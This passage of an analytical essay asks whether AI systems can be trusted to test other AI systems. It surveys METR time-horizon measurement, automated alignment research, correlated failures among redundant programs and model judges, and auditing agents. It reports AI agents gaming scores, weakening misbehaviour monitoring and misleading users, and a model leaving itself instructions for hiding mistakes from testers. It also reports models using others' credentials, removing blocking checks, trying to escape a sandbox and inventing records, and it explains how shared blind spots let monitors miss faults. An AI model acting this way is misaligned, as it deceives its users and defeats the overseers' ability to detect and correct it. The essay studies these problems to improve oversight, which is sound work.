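| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, the gap equals a year and a half of progress. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

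The trend is more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not be equally hard, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

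METR redesigned its test, as timtyler said testers would. Its update of 20 November added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is that METR usually finds out how long a task takes by paying skilled people to do it. A 16-hour task takes two working days. If horizons keep doubling every four months, testers will need tasks of about 128 hours (more than three working weeks) after one year and about 1,000 hours (roughly six months) after two. METR can estimate the times instead, as it already does for some tasks, but that makes its measure of task length less certain.

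### Automated alignment researchers

Machines have done better at work whose results they can score automatically. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weak model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

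Their best method also worked on mathematics, with a score of 0.94, and less well on programming, with 0.47. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system. Some of the agents also tried to game the score. On a programming task, one found that it could get the right answer by running the code, without needing the weak teacher.

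In a larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results. For all ten problems, the best method improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

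The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20 per cent for the human proposals. The human figure is an average over six people, and the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a direct comparison.

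In an experiment directly relevant to the chain of generations, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. The weaker model successfully corrected the stronger one, but the gap in ability between them was very small. Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158 on the general index of ability that Chen and colleagues used.

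Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only some of the abilities their methods might have damaged, and that they didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of it was harmless, such as rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues also expect that alignment may improve more slowly than ability, because some serious faults appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers need many long runs to see them. If so, the gap between ability and alignment would widen even if machines worked on improving both.

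The agents also need a benchmark to work towards, and people write benchmarks only for faults they have noticed. In its assessment of Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests, for example, Anthropic admits that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including an exercise with no legitimate solution.

### What people still contribute

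In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI helped when people were better than it, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. The combinations also tended to do better than either alone on tasks that involved creating something, and worse than the better of the two on tasks that involved making a decision. Testing is a task of the second kind, because testers have to decide whether a system has passed.

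Those experiments used much weaker AI than today's, but later results fit the pattern. Chen and colleagues ran their agents 30 times with a human researcher's idea as a starting point and 30 times without one. The human ideas made no difference, which suggests that people are little use as a source of ideas for agents that can test hundreds of their own.

People are still much better than models at deciding what to measure. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is roughly the division of labour Licklider described, in which people choose the criteria and machines do the rest. He thought it might end by a date that is now 46 years past.

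As long as testing has to wait for people, it can't speed up as much as the machines do. Anthropic expects that evaluating results could become the main bottleneck in alignment research, ahead of finding new ideas. Few people can do this work. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's most immediate concern is that their number is growing too slowly, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers.

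## Whether machine testers can be trusted and fail independently

Because so few people can do the work, machines will have to do more of it. timtyler's symbiosis argument then rests on the unstated premise that the testing machines report truthfully and don't miss the same faults as the systems they test. Neither part of that premise is safe to assume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (October 2026) reported that two agents at OpenAI, one of which was building evaluation tasks, had weakened the monitoring of AI misbehaviour and misled their users about what they had done.

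### Who tests the tester?

A company that uses one AI model to test another needs some reason to trust the tester. It could test the tester with a third model, but then it would need a reason to trust the third, and so on. Ordinary measurement has the same regress. A cook can check her kitchen scales with a one-kilogram bag of sugar, but the factory that filled the bag used scales too. The chain of checks ends at a standard that people have separate reasons to trust, and AI testing needs a similar standard.

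They might end it with a tester simple enough for people to check completely, such as a short program that records network connections. But such a program can test for only simple properties, so it can't be used to judge whether a model's legal advice is honest.

An older model that people have used for years can answer harder questions, but it will be weaker than the system under test, and its good record comes from examining easier systems. Years of use also don't prove that a model can be trusted to test its successors. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, a model in training repeatedly left instructions for later versions of itself about hiding mistakes from testers.

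Using testers of different origins is attractive because no single tester has to be trustworthy. If one lies or overlooks something, another may expose it. Anthropic and OpenAI ran a pilot of this kind in 2025. The method works only if the testers don't all get the same things wrong.

People can also check a random sample of the testers' verdicts, as long as they can recognise a fault. The samples have to be large because good testers make few mistakes. If only five of about 10,000 jobs the testers passed are faulty, someone who rechecks 1,000 of them has about a 41 per cent chance of picking at least one of the faulty ones.

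Probably the best way to measure a machine tester is to plant a fault and see whether the tester finds it. This method doesn't need a second tester to check the result, because whoever planted the fault knows the answer. However, a capable tester might recognise that it is being tested and work harder than usual.

### Three testers with a shared blind spot

If three testers each miss 10 per cent of faults and fail independently, only one fault in a thousand (0.1³) gets past all three.

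Now suppose that 5 per cent of faults lie in a blind spot that all three share, perhaps because they learned from the same data. Each tester still misses 10 per cent overall. Call its miss rate on the remaining faults m. Then

0.05 + 0.95 × m = 0.10, so m ≈ 0.053

and the chance that all three miss a fault is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

About 50 faults in a thousand now get through, even though each tester's individual record is exactly as good as before.

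| Number of testers | Faults all of them miss, if independent | Faults all of them miss, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

With the blind spot, a second tester is well worth having and a third adds almost nothing.

Comparing the testers' findings doesn't reveal their shared blind spot. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and software engineers can similarly estimate undiscovered faults from the overlap between two testers' findings. If there are 1,000 faults, two of these testers will find 900 each, with about 853 in common. The usual estimate of the total is 900 × 900 / 853, or about 950. The testers have found 947 between them, so the estimate implies that about three faults remain, when there are actually 53. The estimate leaves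 out the faults in the blind spot, and the testers' close agreement makes it look reliable.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers faced this problem long before AI testers existed. Those who used *N-version programming*, in which separately written programs vote on each answer, assumed that the programs would fail independently. So did engineers who proposed using one program to check another.

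In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

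Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. At those failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. In the experiment, two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. These are natural mistakes for people who learned the same geometry, and having those people work separately doesn't prevent the mistakes. In Knight and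 Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred in programs from both universities.

About half of the faults found involved two or more programs. Parts of the problem may have been hard for everybody. Debugging may also catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, so shared faults are more likely to survive. If the second explanation is right, AI developers should expect the faults that remain after a lot of testing to be unusually correlated.

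Knight and Leveson studied one fairly small problem, and they claimed only that redundancy may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that N-version programming is useless. The method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately.

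### The same job for coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the interceptor problem to AI. They used 69 combinations of 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million further cases. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

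Using coding tools from different makers did not solve the problem. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs written with different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

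Ron and colleagues also traced some failures to an ambiguous passage about angles in the specification. Knight and Leveson had worked hard to remove ambiguity, and believed it caused none of the shared faults in their experiment. A different model can't be relied on to avoid these failures, since it has to interpret the same passage.

Voting still reduced failures. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million cases and a group of three failed on 131. The worst program failed on 10,469 cases, and the worst group on 419. A company that can't tell in advance which program is bad therefore has a good reason to use three.

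Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of five programs solved 91 per cent of problems completely, compared with 88 per cent for single programs. This gain was 44 per cent of what independent failures would have given. For groups written by a single model, the figure was below 30 per cent. Mixing models therefore helps, but a calculation that assumes they fail independently will predict more than twice the actual benefit.

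### Judges that resemble what they judge

These experiments concern programs that do a job, while a tester has to judge somebody else's work. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied models as judges. They first needed a measure of similarity that allows for chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. The basic measure is

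(actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so if the two models match on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by taking account of how confident each model was.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the answers of 39 others, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble accurate judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the researchers still found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, however,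 the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

This weakens timtyler's premise, because a judge that shares a model's misconceptions will mark its mistakes as correct. It may be a bigger problem that, among the 130 models Goel and colleagues compared, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, the testers will get smarter along with the systems they test, as timtyler expected, but they will also become less independent. The study measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, and its models are now old. It also didn't prove that similarity *causes* the generous marks, which would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

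More recent work with panels of judges points the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges a company added at that correlation, it could never get more than about 2.6.

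All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one question. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9 per cent of the time. The questions came from a collection built to study human disagreement, so "wrong" means only that a model disagreed with most people. But the same calculation for human judges gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's three sets of questions, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the models' shared errors.

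*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) discusses a proof that correlations between pairs of judges, and therefore their average, can't determine how often all the judges are wrong together, which is the figure that matters most. In the example with the blind spot, any two testers both miss about 5.3 per cent of faults. With that figure unchanged, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5.3 per cent.

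Buying testers from different companies is not a reliable way to make them fail independently. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditor from another model family did not reduce the number of errors it shared with the original judge. Pairing a judge that was reluctant to commit with a more decisive one worked better, though this finding is based on only six arrangements. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point also does little to make its errors independent, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). In the same study, removing one group of similar judges corrected 150 of 319 wrong majority verdicts. That required knowing which verdicts were wrong, so anyone assembling an independent panel has to choose its members using questions with known answers.

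### Auditing agents and planted faults

Anthropic has used planted faults to measure AI auditors. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then had teams who didn't know the objective investigate. An AI agent's success rate at this task is much easier to measure than a person's, because the agent can start afresh any number of times, whereas a person knows the answer after the first investigation.

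Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, describes three such agents. The first, an investigator, played the same game as the human teams. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and did much better when Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings. The second wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named, and the third held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying.

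Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of targets in *AuditBench*, with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour across 56 models. They trained the models not to admit these behaviours when asked. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Auditor | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator, one copy | Find a hidden goal | 13% |
| Anthropic's investigator, many copies | Find a hidden goal | 42% |
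| Anthropic's test-writing agent | Write a test that detects a named behaviour | 88% |
| Anthropic's conversation agent | Find planted behaviours | 7 of 10 |
| AuditBench agent, conversation only | Find a hidden behaviour | About 37% |
| AuditBench agent, best tools | Find a hidden behaviour | Above 50% |

The agents were best at testing for something a person had already described, and often missed faults they had to discover themselves. One AuditBench model praised Anthropic's researchers excessively but behaved normally with everyone else, so an agent couldn't observe the fault unless it posed as one of those researchers. Sometimes an agent saw the right evidence but didn't recognise what it meant.

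Even these figures somewhat overstate the agents' success. The AuditBench agent could submit up to ten guesses, and a language model decided whether any of them was right, so the marking also relied on a model that needs testing. Anthropic's conversation agent found its seven behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. Anthropic also warns that artificial faults may differ from those that real models develop.

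At these rates, a clean audit is fairly weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and an auditor finds half of such faults and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to about 5 per cent. With an auditor that finds 13 per cent of such faults, it falls only to 8.8 per cent.

Auditors are much more useful when they do find something. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool that uses AI agents to test models in many situations. When its developers ran it on 14 leading models, it elicited deception and attempts to undermine oversight. In December 2026, OpenAI described auditing agents that use a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. They change the task or its surroundings, then adapt their next attempt to what the model does. These agents have caught models using other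 people's credentials, removing checks that blocked them and trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data. Some models invented replacement records without telling the user.

OpenAI's researchers confirm such findings and, where existing tests missed the problem, turn them into fixed tests for later models. This is timtyler's redesign of the test, with machines finding the problems that prompt it. But OpenAI cautions that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources, and don't show how often the misbehaviour occurs in real use. The company also hasn't published a success rate on planted faults. Its agents have found real faults, but nobody outside the company can say what share they found, whereas Anthropic's experiments measure how much auditors miss, using artificial faults.

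### What people still have to do

People have to decide what counts as a fault. For example, a model that leaves its sandbox to recover a user's lost data is breaking a rule in order to be helpful. An auditing agent can report this, but people have to decide whether the rule should allow an exception, and write the answer clearly enough for machines to apply it. If the wording is unclear, as in the ambiguous passage about angles, several programs can agree on an answer that nobody intended.

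A further reason to involve people is that a vote among models cannot settle questions of value, such as how much privacy a company should give up for better monitoring. Whether the programs launched the interceptor correctly, by contrast, was a matter of geometry. A panel can predict what most people would say, and Kohli's panel did so with 72 per cent accuracy on one set of questions, about the same as its best single member.

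People also supply the known answers that testers use to check machine judges. Kohli cites a theorem by Dorner and colleagues showing that when a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction for its bias can reduce the number of known answers needed by more than half. Testers who would otherwise need 1,000 still need at least 500. Judges of a superintelligence would almost certainly be no more capable than it, and people might be unable to provide even the 500.

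Machine testers also can't be held responsible in the way a company can. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can fine a company or order it to change its practices, which gives the people who run it a reason to look for blind spots, but punishing an auditing agent would not create such a reason.

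OpenAI has since let four outside organisations examine its models and its testing. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. This is a sensible way to end the regress, because the outsiders have different employers and their own reputations to protect. But they will be less independent if they all use the same few models to read the evidence, as METR and Redwood did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack with a model that had taken part in it.

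### When the reviewer trusts the machine

People can keep their formal role in testing while contributing less and less to it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI now monitors its models. Simple probes watch a model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents read the full record and decide whether a person needs to intervene. When a model reached the internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. No person could have reviewed all the models' activity that quickly. But if the system misses a problem, nobody gets an alert to review.

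A reviewer who does see everything may still defer to the machine. Suppose the machine misses 10 per cent of faults and a careful reviewer working independently would miss 30 per cent. Together they should miss 3 per cent. But if she accepts four out of five of the machine's passes without really looking, she catches only 14 per cent of the faults it missed, and 8.6 per cent of all faults get past both. The company's records would still list two checks, and a manager who multiplied their miss rates would believe that only 3 per cent got through.

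Even a diligent reviewer may behave this way. If nearly all of the machine's passes are right, nearly all of her checks will find nothing wrong, and she probably has other work. As machine testers improve, she has more reason to trust any particular verdict but gets less practice at spotting a bad one. This worries Goel and colleagues because people are likely to defer more to AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to find, and the mistakes also become more alike as this happens.

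Companies can make it harder for reviewers to defer to the machine. They can have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, at least on a random sample, and compare the two. They can also borrow a method from airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they miss. An AI company could plant records of known misbehaviour among the ones its machines have passed. This would show whether reviewers are still paying attention, but only to the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody had thought to plant.
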